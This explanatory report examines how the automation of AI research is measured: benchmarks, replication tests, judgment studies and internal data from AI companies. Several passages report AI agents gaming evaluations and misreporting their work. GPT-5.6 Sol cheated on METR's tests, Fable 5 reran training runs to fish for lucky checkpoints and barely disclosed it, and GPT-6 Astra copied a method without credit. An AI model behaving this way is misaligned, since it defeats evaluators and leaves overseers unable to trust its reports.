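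Equal steps on the time-horizon scale are not equally difficult either. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) recalculated the horizons of 26 models on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with length. Two-minute tasks turned out to be nearly as hard for AI as 30-minute tasks, while difficulty rose with length almost everywhere else. Raising a model's horizon from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

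The rate of progress is more certain than the time horizon of any one model. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, accounts for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but the horizons changed more. METR's averages leave out people who tried a task and failed, and including them raised the horizons by 28 to 47% because it increased the estimated length of the tasks.

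### Running out of hard tasks

A benchmark is saturated when the best models solve nearly all of it, so it can no longer distinguish a good model from a better one. METR's original tasks mostly took people eight hours or less. METR added longer ones, but its *February 2026 progress report* describes even the expanded set as nearly saturated.

In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra of METR forecast that the longest time horizon of any model would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year. The leading model at the time, Claude Opus 4.5, had a horizon of about five hours. Within two months its successor, Opus 4.6, had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, and Cotra called the forecast much too conservative in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026). If the horizon had kept doubling every seven months from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 59 minutes, it would have been only a little over three hours by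 then.

The 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6, however, ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. The newsletter Understanding AI explains that to locate a model's limit, METR needs some tasks the model can do and some it can't. Opus 4.6 could do some of METR's hardest tasks. Long tasks are also expensive to time, and Cotra notes that METR has fewer of them and has more often had to guess how long they would take a person.

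According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, METR estimated the time horizon of an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at "at least 16 hours" and said this was about as much as it could measure. Only five of METR's 228 tasks took people that long, so one extra success raises the success rate on those tasks by 20 percentage points.

In June 2026 METR could not give a reliable figure for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which Metavert attributes to cheating by the model. Cheating is a particular danger when a program does the scoring, because the program only checks what its designers thought to check. For example, a program that measures speed might accept code that looks up stored answers instead of calculating them. So a check can be automatic and easy to run but still unreliable, and a stronger agent is more likely to find what it misses.

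Scores on the Kaggle competitions also rose quickly. *The FM Agent* (2025) describes an agent that came first on the leaderboard in 33 of MLE-bench's 75 competitions. A year earlier, the best agent had won a medal of any kind in only about one competition in six.

METR's November 2026 update adds much longer and more open-ended tasks. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn that these capabilities are also becoming harder to measure.

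Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, criticizes the horizons on different grounds, comparing them with data that OpenAI and Google have published about AI's work inside the companies. He calculates that, at a success rate of 80%, benchmarks imply horizons 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. He estimated the benchmark horizons from another index of AI capabilities, so the exact ratios are doubtful. But one would expect the benchmark horizons to be longer if benchmark tasks are tidier than real ones and METR's timings come from people who are new to the code.

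### Newer benchmarks

Several recent benchmarks cover parts of AI research that Kaggle competitions leave out. In *PostTrainBench* (2026), agents improve language models of up to four billion parameters after their main training, using any data that does not contaminate the test. This work is much closer to what employees of AI companies do than a Kaggle task such as predicting how a vaccine breaks down, and the agent has more decisions to make.

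The same paper describes a 2025 benchmark based on the NanoGPT speedrun, in which people compete to train a small language model as fast as possible. Agents try to reproduce the improvements people have already found. Even with hints, the best agents achieved only 46% of the human speed-up. Hints help separate research tasks because they give the agent the idea and leave mostly engineering. The low score was therefore evidence that the agents of 2025 had trouble with engineering and not only with ideas.

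*Singularity-Bench* (2026) is about whether agents can build other agents. It cites Φ-Bench, which tests whether language models can engineer the infrastructure that runs them. Epoch AI's task list includes such work, but the older benchmarks barely cover it.

These additions make the benchmarks a better sample of research engineering. The benchmarks still leave out choosing what to work on and most of the interpretation of results. Tests such as PaperBench, in which agents replicate published research, need more complicated grading.

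Researchers can also use a benchmark task to measure uplift, or how much more a person gets done with AI, which five of Owen's participants wanted measured. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) reports a pilot study in which people had eight hours of their own working time to make a fine-tuning program run faster. They were randomly assigned either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the result that others reached in eight hours with Opus 4.6, so they were about 1.8 times as fast.

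The figure compares two AI models, so the gain over working without AI could be much larger. It also comes from one task, and METR chose performance engineering, which can be scored with a timer. Someone who spent those eight hours deciding which of two projects to drop might gain much less from the newer model, and no program could measure the difference.

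## Tests of replication and research judgment

A program can time code or count a model's errors, but it cannot easily tell whether someone has replicated a research paper. An agent might write correct code but never run it, or run every experiment and get results that differ from the paper's. *PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) divided each replication into small requirements and used an AI model to check them one at a time.

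### Replicating a paper from scratch

The benchmark uses 20 papers that the organizers of ICML 2024, a leading machine learning conference, selected for special attention. An agent gets a paper and some clarifications from its authors, and must write all the code for the experiments, including a script that runs everything. It may search the internet but may not look at the authors' code or other replications. The testers then run the script on a fresh machine, which makes it harder to pass off invented numbers as results.

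The requirements form a tree. At the top is the replication of the whole paper. Below it are the paper's main contributions, and below those are more and more specific requirements, until an expert could check each one in less than 15 minutes. One of the paper's authors helped write each tree, which took several weeks. The 20 trees have 8,316 requirements at the lowest level, and the agent passes or fails each of them. There are three types:

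- **Code development (3,674 requirements):** the agent's code appears to implement part of the paper correctly.
- **Execution (4,076):** the script ran that part and produced an output.
- **Result match (566):** the output agrees with what the paper reports.

Matching every result would be enough to replicate a paper. Starace and colleagues added the other two types to give agents credit for partial progress.

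Each requirement has a weight for its importance relative to the others under the same heading, and the heading's score is the weighted average of their scores. The table shows this calculation for an invented branch for a paper on sparse attention.

| Heading and weight | Requirement and weight | Type | Result | Heading's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Method (2) | The code limits attention to the nearest thousand words (3) | Code development | Pass | 0.75 |
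| | The code tests the model on long documents (1) | Code development | Fail | |
| Experiment (1) | The retraining run finished (1) | Execution | Pass | 0.5 |
| | The test ran and recorded scores (1) | Execution | Fail | |
| Finding (1) | The new model is nearly as accurate as the old one (1) | Result match | Fail | 0 |

The branch scores (2 × 0.75 + 1 × 0.5 + 1 × 0) / 4 = 0.5, so the agent gets half the credit without reproducing the finding. The code that limits attention is worth 37.5% of the branch, more than the finding, which is worth 25%.

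### Checking the AI grader

Experts needed tens of hours to grade one attempt, so OpenAI used its model o3-mini instead. The model judges one requirement at a time, using the paper and the most relevant of the agent's files. To check its grading, Starace and colleagues compared its verdicts with human grades on partial replications of five papers. They measured agreement by the F1 score, which falls when the grader wrongly passes or fails work. A perfect grader scores 1, and random guessing scored 0.49.

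The AI grader scored 0.83 and cost about $66 per attempt. It was most reliable on matching results (0.94), followed by execution (0.82) and code (0.72). This makes sense, because comparing two sets of numbers is easier than judging from reading code whether it would work. The grader's lower reliability on code is a weakness in the benchmark, since agents earned nearly all their points for code.

| Attempt | Overall | Code development | Execution | Result match |
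|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 20 papers | 21.0% | 35.4% | 1.8% | 0.7% |
| o1, prompted to work in small steps, 20 papers | 24.4% | 43.3% | 4.5% | 0.0% |
| Best human attempt, 3 papers | 41.4% | 72.4% | 20.4% | 8.9% |

The human participants had a PhD in machine learning or were studying for one, and their attempts lasted 48 hours. On the same three papers, OpenAI's o1 scored 26.6%. It led at first but barely improved after the first hour, and the participants overtook it after about a day. The agents' scripts ran for only five and a half minutes on average, although the testers allowed 12 hours, so most agents cannot have run many serious experiments.

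An agent can match a result only if it has already written the right code and run it, so an early mistake lowers its score at every later stage. The low scores for matching results therefore do not show that analyzing results is especially hard for AI. Even the best people matched few results in the time they had. Like other benchmarks, this one leaves out work that is expensive to check. The team excluded papers that needed several machines for training or new data from human participants.

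### Later tests of replication

These scores come from models that are now far out of date. Agents have since become very good at an easier task, CORE-Bench, in which they receive a paper's code and data and have to rerun them. According to Anthropic's June 2026 essay *When AI builds itself*, the best success rate rose from about 20% in 2024 to nearly the maximum fifteen months later.

Testing replication from scratch costs more. One attempt by o1 at all 20 papers cost about $8,000, not including grading. OpenAI therefore offers a cheaper version that grades the code without running it, and *What Makes AI Research Replicable?* (2025) used part of this version. But o1's scores on the two versions correlated at only 0.48, and the cheaper version doesn't grade execution or results, where agents did worst.

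InnovationEval, a test that Epoch AI published in October 2026, included both invention and replication. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) gave Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol 3,000 processor-hours each to invent a better way of training a model after its main training. They compared the results with SDPO, a method in which a model learns from its own mistakes, which came from a recent paper that neither model had seen. Fable 5's method brought no improvement. Sol's method, which it seems to have copied from earlier ones, achieved 15% of SDPO's gain for the same training time.

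Both agents also repeated almost identical training runs, which improved their scores by luck. If the scores of identical runs have a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten will be about 1.5 points above average, so a useless method can look like progress. In its notes, Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". In their write-ups, Fable 5 mentioned its reruns only briefly and Sol did not mention its own.

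Two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1, had probably read the SDPO paper during training. Astra got the best score by rebuilding part of SDPO, without mentioning the source. Fable 5.1 tried to implement SDPO but gave up after several bad results. Neither matched the original, and neither did Fable 5 when the testers gave it the paper's text. These models could not fully carry out an idea they already had, although many interviewees had expected ideas to be the hardest part of research for AI. The evidence is thin because the test covers only one paper.

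### Predicting which idea will work

Wen, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, tested whether AI can predict which research ideas will work. Their system reads descriptions of two ideas with the same goal, such as two ways of getting past a model's safety training, and predicts which will do better on more of the benchmarks used to compare them.

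Both ideas in a pair had to appear in the same conference paper, because results from different papers may depend on different settings. The researchers used 6,000 pairs for training and 1,585 for testing. Every test pair included at least one idea published after June 1, 2024, the training data cutoff of their base model, GPT-4.1. Students checked the test pairs against the papers.

GPT-4.1 was right about 52% of the time. It was right 77% of the time after fine-tuning on the outcomes of the 6,000 pairs and with a tool for finding earlier papers. Leading models without this training, including OpenAI's o3, did about as well as chance. Each model answered every question twice, with the ideas in a different order, and got no credit if its answers disagreed.

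Wen and colleagues then compared the system with 25 researchers in language processing, on 45 difficult pairs from five topics. Five researchers judged each pair, taking about nine minutes each. Their majority vote was right on 22 pairs (48.9%), and the system was right on 29 (64.4%). Counting only the most accurate researcher on each topic, chosen after the results were in, raises the human score to 27 (60%). With so few pairs, the system's true accuracy on questions like these could be from about 50% to 77%, so it may be no better than the best researchers.

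The experts agreed only slightly more often than chance about which ideas would work. On average, they agreed with their group's majority 75% of the time. Five people tossing coins would agree with their majority 69% of the time, because each person's own vote counts towards the majority.

The system relies partly on superficial features, or on things correlated with them, but does not depend on any one of them. Papers usually report that their own new method beats older ones, so picking the newer idea would be a shortcut that often gives the right answer. But the system did about equally well when the older idea had won. Adding the names of famous labs to the losing ideas did not mislead it much either. The researchers also had a language model suggest other possible shortcuts, such as preferring more mathematical ideas, and tested 289 of them. Average accuracy was 81.3% on pairs where the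 shortcut pointed to the winner and 68.5% where it pointed to the loser.

Published papers are also an unusual sample, because many failed ideas never appear in print. For a harder test, Wen and colleagues used unpublished ideas from another study, about half of them written by AI. Researchers in that study spent an average of 103 hours implementing each idea. The system had to predict whether the new idea would beat an existing method, and it was right on 21 of 33 pairs (63.6%). Random guessing would do at least that well about 8% of the time.

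If a team can test only one idea from each pair, a system with 64% accuracy would pick the better idea 64 times out of 100, compared with 50 by chance. But the better idea may still be useless, and the system does not predict how much better it will be. A team choosing among a hundred ideas needs to know whether any of them is worth testing.

### Choosing the next step

Researchers make many smaller choices in the middle of a project, such as what to try after an experiment fails. Anthropic tested these choices using records of its researchers' sessions with Claude Code, its coding agent, from January to March 2026. The researchers were working on open-ended problems, such as finding out why a training run kept crashing.

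The company selected 129 moments when a researcher had taken a detour that held up the work. It showed Claude models the session up to that point and asked each for the next step. Another Claude model, which could see how the session had turned out, then judged whether the AI's step or the researcher's was better. Opus 4.5, the company's best model in November 2025, won 51% of the comparisons. Mythos Preview, from April 2026, won 64%.

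These figures come only from cases in which the researcher had chosen badly, so they do not mean that Claude has better judgment than Anthropic's researchers. Anthropic acknowledges this and uses the human choice as a fixed standard for comparing models. It also ran the test on 127 moments when the researcher's next step had been strong, and the models' suggestions won only about 20% of the time in those cases.

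The two results can be combined to roughly estimate the model's overall win rate. If a fraction d of all such moments are detours, and the model wins 64% of those and 20% of the rest, the overall rate is 0.64d + 0.20(1 − d). This exceeds half only if more than 68% of the moments are detours, which seems unlikely for skilled researchers. However, a model that proposed the same strong step as the researcher might not count as winning, so its suggestions could be good even if its win rate is low.

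The judge also knew what had happened after the researcher's step, but nobody had tried the AI's suggestion. Such a judge will tend to mark the researcher down when the session went badly and up when it went well, which could produce part of the gap between 64% and 20%. This matters less for comparing the models, since all of them faced the same cases and the same kind of judge. The rise from 51% to 64% is therefore the more useful finding, although with 129 cases each figure has a margin of error of about eight or nine percentage points. A stronger test would continue the session from both the researcher's step and the AI's suggestion and compare the results.

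### Grading research work by hand

Epoch AI has tried a slower method, in which people grade AI's work as they would a colleague's. In February 2026, Ho, one of the three people behind Epoch AI's task list, tested AI agents on his own work, and they failed every task (Epoch AI, *How close is AI to taking my job*). Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe the larger test that Epoch AI built next. Its 11 tasks range from designing graphics to drafting short research articles.

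The score is the percentage of an employee's requirements that the AI's work meets. At 100%, Epoch AI would be willing to hand over the task. In October 2026 the two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) warn in *We tried to automate Epoch* that this does not mean AI is 65% of the way to automating the work. The requirements it meets may be the easy ones, and someone still has to find and fix the unmet ones.

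In a small experiment on other models, GPT-6 Astra set the limit on answer length too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. This engineering mistake became a mistake in judgment when the AI reported the failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. A careful researcher would have suspected the setup first. In general, the AI did better on clearly defined work, such as coding and data analysis, than on work that required judgment. It could produce promising research directions but had trouble turning them into runnable experiments.

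Epoch AI repeated the test in November with newer models. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of the six models met the standard for employees on any task. They included Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which have the highest scores on Epoch AI's index of benchmark results, so leading that index doesn't guarantee that a model can do the work to that standard. Two Claude models, however, reached the level of a contractor at analyzing a data center.

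In the research tasks, models repeatedly reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and had trouble picking out the key findings. They also preferred their own work to better work by people, which is a reason for caution about Anthropic's next-step test, where a Claude model judged other Claude models.

Epoch AI set the standard itself, and its staff study trends in AI rather than train leading models, so the scores are only indirect evidence about work at AI companies. The test also becomes harder as AI improves. Hong and colleagues removed the task of making a basic chart because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable one on the first try, and Epoch AI now partly automates that step. "None of the tasks" therefore refers only to the tasks that remained.

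### Judgment that can and cannot be checked later

A team choosing between two ways of doing sparse attention can't look up the right answer, but it can find out later by retraining the model both ways. That would take about 4,000 processor-hours, or three weeks on eight chips. The ideas in the study by Wen and colleagues also have to be tried to learn whether they work, as do most next steps in a debugging session, where the answer may come within hours.

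Skill at choosing a research program is harder to test. Suppose a company must decide whether to spend three years making attention more efficient or looking for a replacement. It will see what the chosen program produced, but not what the other would have produced. The result will also depend on luck, the people involved and what competitors publish in the meantime. Even after three years, managers may disagree about whether the program succeeded.

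This affects how AI can learn judgment as well as how people can test it. GPT-4.1 became good at comparing ideas only after training on thousands of known outcomes. Training it on samples of its own reasoning that had led to correct answers left it at about 48%. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) also uses known outcomes, taken from public benchmark leaderboards, to train much smaller models. Nobody could collect the results of thousands of research programs, including those that companies rejected.

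AI may still learn to choose research programs. Anthropic argues that most progress in AI comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it, so day-to-day research is largely a series of small decisions. On this view, AI may lack research taste for a while and then acquire it, as happened with explaining jokes. Matching people's judgment may also not be hard, since the experts in Wen's study could not predict which ideas would work.

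The company also describes a project in which Claude agents investigated how well a weaker model can supervise a stronger one. The agents proposed the hypotheses and designed all the experiments. They closed 97% of the performance gap between the weak model and the strong model trained on correct answers, while two human researchers had closed 23% in about a week. The agents worked a combined 800 hours and used about $18,000 of computing power.

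But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, so the agents could get a numerical score for each idea. Their result also did not carry over cleanly to full-scale models. Anthropic reports that Claude remains much weaker than people at choosing goals. In political science, Hall and Myers (2026), in *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, similarly found that the newest models designed better studies than those a leading political scientist had published, but mostly failed to choose better questions.

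The disagreement depends on whether skill at choices with quick results carries over to choices whose results take years. The system built by Wen and colleagues was right on 77% of published pairs but only 63.6% of unpublished ones, and those were still short projects with a clear score. With only 33 unpublished pairs, the drop could be partly chance. If the drop is real, the system loses some skill even on projects slightly different from its training data, and a three-year research program differs much more. Researchers could record which programs AI and people would choose today and compare those choices with later results, but they would have to wait years and would see results only for funded programs.

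## Measurements inside AI companies

Benchmarks and replication tests cover only the tasks their designers chose. AI companies have records of what their researchers work on, and in September 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic published figures drawn from such records. Anthropic estimated the share of its research that AI already does. OpenAI measured how much its researchers use AI agents and how often the agents succeed.

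### Anthropic's automation index

In July 2026 Anthropic sampled a fifth of its research staff each week, and a Claude agent listed about 15,000 tasks they were doing. The agent took the tasks from work records, Slack messages and other internal documents, according to a Chinese news report, IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). Anthropic grouped the tasks into 542 categories, 378 of them at the finest level of detail, and then froze the list.

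Claude first investigates how staff do each category of work and how much AI contributes. A separate Claude model then rates each category's level of automation from 0 to 5, on a scale Anthropic adapted from Epoch AI's.

In August, 26% of the work was at level 4, where AI does most of a task and a person supervises, up from less than 1% in February. None reached level 5. Over 90% was at level 3 or above, so roughly 65% must have been at level 3, where AI does large parts of a task under close direction. Anthropic will publish the measures regularly, according to Reuters' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* (2026).

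Freezing the list keeps the monthly figures comparable, but the list gets out of date. If researchers start coordinating teams of agents, a list based on July's work may have no category for it. The list also depends on what people write down. Code always leaves a record, but researchers may decide to drop a project in a conversation that nobody records, so the index probably misses more judgment than engineering.

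The 26% figure does not show which kinds of work AI leads. That work could be almost entirely debugging and monitoring, which Owen's participants expected to be easier to automate, or it could include some planning.

The index also does not measure how much faster the research goes, since the same value is compatible with different speedups. Suppose work at level 4 takes people a quarter of the time it would take without AI, work at level 3 takes 70% of the time, and the rest takes the same time. The total is then 0.26 × 0.25 + 0.65 × 0.7 + 0.09 = 0.61 of the original time, and researchers are about 1.6 times as fast. If level 4 takes only a tenth of the time and level 3 takes half, they are about 2.3 times as fast.

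### When two people rate the same task

Anthropic also had staff rate some of the work to check the model's ratings. The model and a staff member chose the same level 59% of the time and came within one level of each other 97% of the time. Two staff members chose the same level only 35% of the time.

That is very low. Two people who picked at random among levels 2, 3 and 4 would match a third of the time. Statisticians often correct for this by calculating how much of the possible agreement beyond chance the raters achieved:

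corrected agreement = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If raters would agree a third of the time by chance, agreement corrected for chance is about 0.03 between two staff members and 0.39 between the model and a staff member, where 1 is perfect agreement. These figures are only illustrative, because the true rate of chance agreement depends on how often staff used each rating. The 97% is also weaker evidence of agreement than it seems, because a rater who gave every category a 3 would come within one level of every 2, 3 and 4.

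A model can agree with staff more often than they agree with each other by choosing the middle of the range, so the model's higher agreement does not prove that it rates more accurately than they do. If half of the staff would rate a task 3, a quarter 2 and a quarter 4, two staff members chosen at random would agree 37.5% of the time, but a model that always answered 3 would agree with half of the staff.

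Some of the disagreement may reflect real differences in how researchers work rather than error. One researcher may hand all debugging to an agent while a colleague still does it by hand. Both could rate their own work correctly and end up two levels apart. In that case debugging has no single automation level at the company, and a rating can only describe typical practice.

Either way, the 35% is a reason for caution about every rated task list, including Epoch AI's, where three people agreed on one joint rating for each task. Anthropic's staff usually differ on the exact level even though they know their own company's work, so one expert may rate a task 3 while an equally good one rates it 2 or 4. If two lists differ by one level on the same task, the difference is probably meaningless, but a gap of two or three levels is more likely to be real. Averaging ratings from many people would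 help, because an average varies less than one person's rating.

### How one rating changes the headline figure

A headline figure such as "AI leads 26% of the work" counts only the categories rated at or above a certain level, so it can change sharply when a category's rating crosses that level. The table shows an invented example with five categories.

| Category | Share of work | Rating |
|---|---|---|
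| Debugging | 30% | 4 |
| Writing experiment code | 25% | 3 |
| Monitoring runs | 20% | 3 |
| Analyzing results | 15% | 3 |
| Choosing research directions | 10% | 2 |

AI leads 30% of the work in this basket. If the rater raises the rating for experiment code from 3 to 4, the share rises to 55%, although the average rating rises only from 3.2 to 3.45. If the rater instead raises the rating for choosing research directions from 2 to 3, the share stays at 30%, even though AI has started to do large parts of what may be the most important task.

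The overall share depends as much on how the categories are weighted as on their ratings. With equal weights for every category, AI leads 20% of the basket, and raising the rating for experiment code increases this share to 40%. Weighting the categories by staff time, number of tasks or importance would give different shares for the same ratings.

One rating matters far less when there are hundreds of categories. If Anthropic's 378 most detailed categories all had the same weight, moving one of them across the line would change the share by about a quarter of a percentage point. But mistakes may not cancel out, even when the rater is as likely to rate a task too high as too low, because there can be more work just below the line than above it. Suppose AI really leads 22% of the work, another 70% belongs at level 3, just below the line, and the rater puts a tenth of each group on the wrong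 side. The measured share loses 2.2 points and gains 7, which brings it to 26.8%.

Such mistakes are unlikely to explain the whole rise, because the February figure was only 1%. It would have been much higher if most of the work had already been at level 3 and the rater had often confused level 3 with level 4. Either the rater rarely makes this mistake, or most of the work was still below level 3 in February. In both cases AI's role grew a great deal in six months, though the exact figure of 26% is less certain than the growth itself.

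### OpenAI's records of agent use

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published eleven days before Anthropic's figures, is mostly about the company's coding agents and contains no ratings of automation levels. By mid-August, agents in the research organization ran for a total of 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labour. Before June, they had run for less time than people worked. The median researcher used more than $600 of AI a day at customer prices, and the top tenth used more than $7,000. OpenAI counts everyone in the research organization as a researcher, including infrastructure engineers and managers.

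Running time measures activity rather than results, so an agent that spends eight hours on a hopeless approach adds a full workday to the total. The number of experiments per person has a similar limitation. It rose along with the use of agents and reached a record in August, but OpenAI notes that its computing power also grew a lot.

OpenAI used Epoch AI's task list to sort the agents' output by type of work, measuring it in tokens, the small pieces of text a model produces. In January, most of the output was code for research and infrastructure. By August, output had grown in every category, notably in technical help and in monitoring runs. High-level planning was still a very small share of the total.

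This fits the view that planning is harder to automate, but counting tokens exaggerates the difference. Owen's participants considered planning extremely important but spent little dedicated time on it. Choosing between two projects might take one page of text, while carrying out the chosen one could take thousands of lines of code. Planning would therefore produce a small share of the tokens even if agents did all of it.

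Better evidence comes from technical support, which researchers used to get from each other. Several OpenAI teams held office hours to help researchers whose experiments did not run. Attendance fell in 2026, and one team stopped holding sessions. Posts in one of the main internal channels for technical support also declined, and OpenAI knows of no other human-run channel that took over the questions. Researchers could presumably still ask a colleague, so the decline suggests that they found the agents' help good enough.

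OpenAI also measured how often agents completed the tasks researchers gave them. An AI classifier estimated how long each task would have taken a person and whether the agent had completed it. From January to July, success rates generally rose across several levels of difficulty. But more than half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention.

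The share of all such tasks that agents completed alone is lower still, because the figure counts only successes. For example, if agents succeeded at 70% of the tasks and needed help with 55% of those successes, they would have completed 31.5% of all tasks alone. An intervention might be anything from a one-line clarification to rescuing a failing task, so the count does not show how much time people spent helping.

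The success rates cover only tasks for which the classifier could find a definite outcome. This makes the rates more reliable but excludes much of the work that is hard to check, where many researchers expect AI to do worst. A company's records can therefore have the same bias as a benchmark, even though nobody selected the tasks in advance.

OpenAI says its systems can now do the work of a research intern, meaning well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set priorities, judge which ideas to pursue and decide whether to scale a system up. The company expects overall progress to be slower than its figures for agent use suggest, because the tasks hardest to automate will take up more of researchers' effort, and computing power may become a tighter limit.

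In August, OpenAI restricted work on its Astra model for security reasons, and the chips allocated to models of that class fell by 59.2% in a week. Increased allocation to other models offset about 85% of the decline. This supports the point about computing power, because researchers evidently had plenty of other experiments waiting for chips, as one of Forethought's interviewees had described in 2024.

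### Did Anthropic's staff become four times as productive?

Companies can also ask their staff how much AI helps. In one survey by Anthropic, employees estimated that they used Claude in 60% of their work and that it raised their productivity by 50%. They used it most for fixing errors in code and understanding existing code. Later estimates were much higher. In November 2025, the heaviest users at Anthropic reported a median uplift of 2x and a mean above 3x, according to figures quoted in a LessWrong thread by wunan. In a March 2026 poll of 130 research staff, the median respondent estimated that they produced about four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview, gentic.news reports.

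Anthropic included the fourfold figure in its system card for Mythos Preview, the document that describes a new model's abilities and risks. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* objects that nobody outside the company could tell what the figure meant. The public did not know how Anthropic had worded the question or how long people had spent on their answers. Redwood Research, a nonprofit that works on AI safety, distinguishes four things that "uplift" could mean:

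- **Serial labour acceleration:** how many times faster everyone would have to work, without AI, to be as productive as they are with it.
- **Parallel labour acceleration:** how many times more staff of the same quality the company would need without AI.
- **Current work acceleration:** how much longer last week's work would have taken without AI.
- **Fraction of work done by AI:** for example, the share of code that AI writes.

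Estimates of AI's benefit for the same week of work can differ widely, depending on how they count tasks that people would not have done without AI. A researcher might work 40 hours with AI and finish what would have taken 160 hours by hand, so her current work acceleration is four times. But 100 of those 160 hours might be for extra charts and tests that she would never have made by hand. The work she would have done anyway would have taken 60 hours, so if the extras are worth little, AI is about as useful to her as working 1.5 times as fast. In Anthropic's earlier survey, 27% of the AI-assisted work consisted of tasks that people would not otherwise have done.

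Redwood Research's own low-confidence guess was a serial labour acceleration of about 1.55 times, or 1.75 times for research engineering alone. It also worked out what a true fourfold acceleration would do to AI progress. In its model, research speed depends on labour and on computing power for experiments:

research speed = (labour acceleration)^0.55 × (growth in computing power for experiments)^0.45

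If labour goes four times as fast and computing power stays the same, research goes about 2.15 times as fast. Redwood Research attributes roughly two thirds of AI progress to research and the other third to larger training runs, which extra labour does not speed up. Overall progress is then about 1.75 times as fast. If labour goes only 1.55 times as fast, the same formula puts overall progress at less than 1.2 times as fast.

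The exponents are guesses, and the estimated speed-up depends on them. Redwood Research considers values from 0.3 to 0.7 for labour somewhat plausible, and over that range a fourfold acceleration speeds up progress by a factor of between 1.3 and 2.1.

It also disputes the system card's reassurance that doubling the speed of progress would require about ten times the uplift Anthropic had observed. Ten times the reported fourfold uplift would be fortyfold, but in Redwood Research's model a little over fivefold is enough. One way to reconcile the two is that the survey mostly recorded general impressions, so "four times" was not an exact figure.

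There is good reason to doubt such surveys. In METR's 2025 trial, developers believed that AI had sped them up when it had slowed them down. METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report in May and concluded that the report's staff survey provided little evidence about risk, because of the small sample, the coarse questions and the way Anthropic had framed them.

Anthropic reports that its engineers contributed eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. The company calls this "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain" because it measures the quantity of code and not its quality. Thomas Kwa of METR argues that the figure is still informative. Kwa (2026) calculates that if the new code is as good and as concise as the old, every standard economic model implies that coding agents alone make researchers more than twice as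 productive. Others at METR disagree with the assumptions.

A formula like Redwood Research's can convert an increase in code into an estimated gain in research output. If coding has a weight of one third and all other work has two thirds, eight times as much code doubles output (8^(1/3) = 2). A higher weight for coding gives a larger gain. The weak point is the quality of the code. If AI needs twice as many lines for the same job, eight times as much code does only four times as much work, and output rises by a factor of about 1.6.

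### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

Researchers can measure a company's pace of progress without asking anyone how productive they feel. From August 12 to October 29, 2026, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked inside Anthropic to find out whether AI was speeding up its research. They interviewed around 15 employees and studied data on benchmark scores, computing power, staff numbers and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The data included unreleased models, but METR did not have unrestricted access to those models or to Anthropic's systems, according to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026).

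METR estimates that progress on well-specified tasks is now roughly twice as fast as it was from March 2024 to October 2025. The estimate is based partly on Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's index of benchmark results. Since October 2025, that index has risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

The result depends on how METR analyzes the scores. Other reasonable analyses give between 1.1 and 2.9 times, and including models from other developers gives 1.4 times. Bot Mutiny relays two possible explanations for the lower figure. Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, which would exaggerate the acceleration, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models. The benchmarks are also increasingly saturated.

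Faster progress could have causes other than AI, such as more chips or more staff. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute is not the cause. It guesses that AI causes about 80% of the acceleration at the current pace, but thinks other factors probably had a large influence when the acceleration began in late 2025.

METR's account is less detailed about which work AI speeds up. According to a summary on the website Globaia, the gain comes mainly from AI helping researchers rather than working alone. AI cannot yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without human help, although researchers described "signs of life". This agrees with Anthropic's index, in which most of the work is at level 3 and none is at level 5. METR gives no separate figures for the stages of training, so its assessment cannot confirm or correct ratings of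 individual tasks.

METR's estimate allows a comparison with the dispute over fourfold output. If progress has doubled and AI caused 80% of the increase, AI alone would have made progress 1.8 times as fast. Under Redwood Research's formula, that requires a serial labour acceleration of about 4.2 times. If AI's share is again 80%, METR's plausible range for the overall speed-up in progress, 1.3 to 3 times, corresponds to a labour acceleration of roughly 1.7 to 9 times.

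The calculation counts against the system card's statement that a doubling would take ten times the uplift of that spring. Either AI's effect on Anthropic's research grew enormously in about half a year, or the company had overestimated the uplift a doubling requires. The calculation does not show that the staff were right in March, because they had newer models by October and the formula is itself a rough guess.

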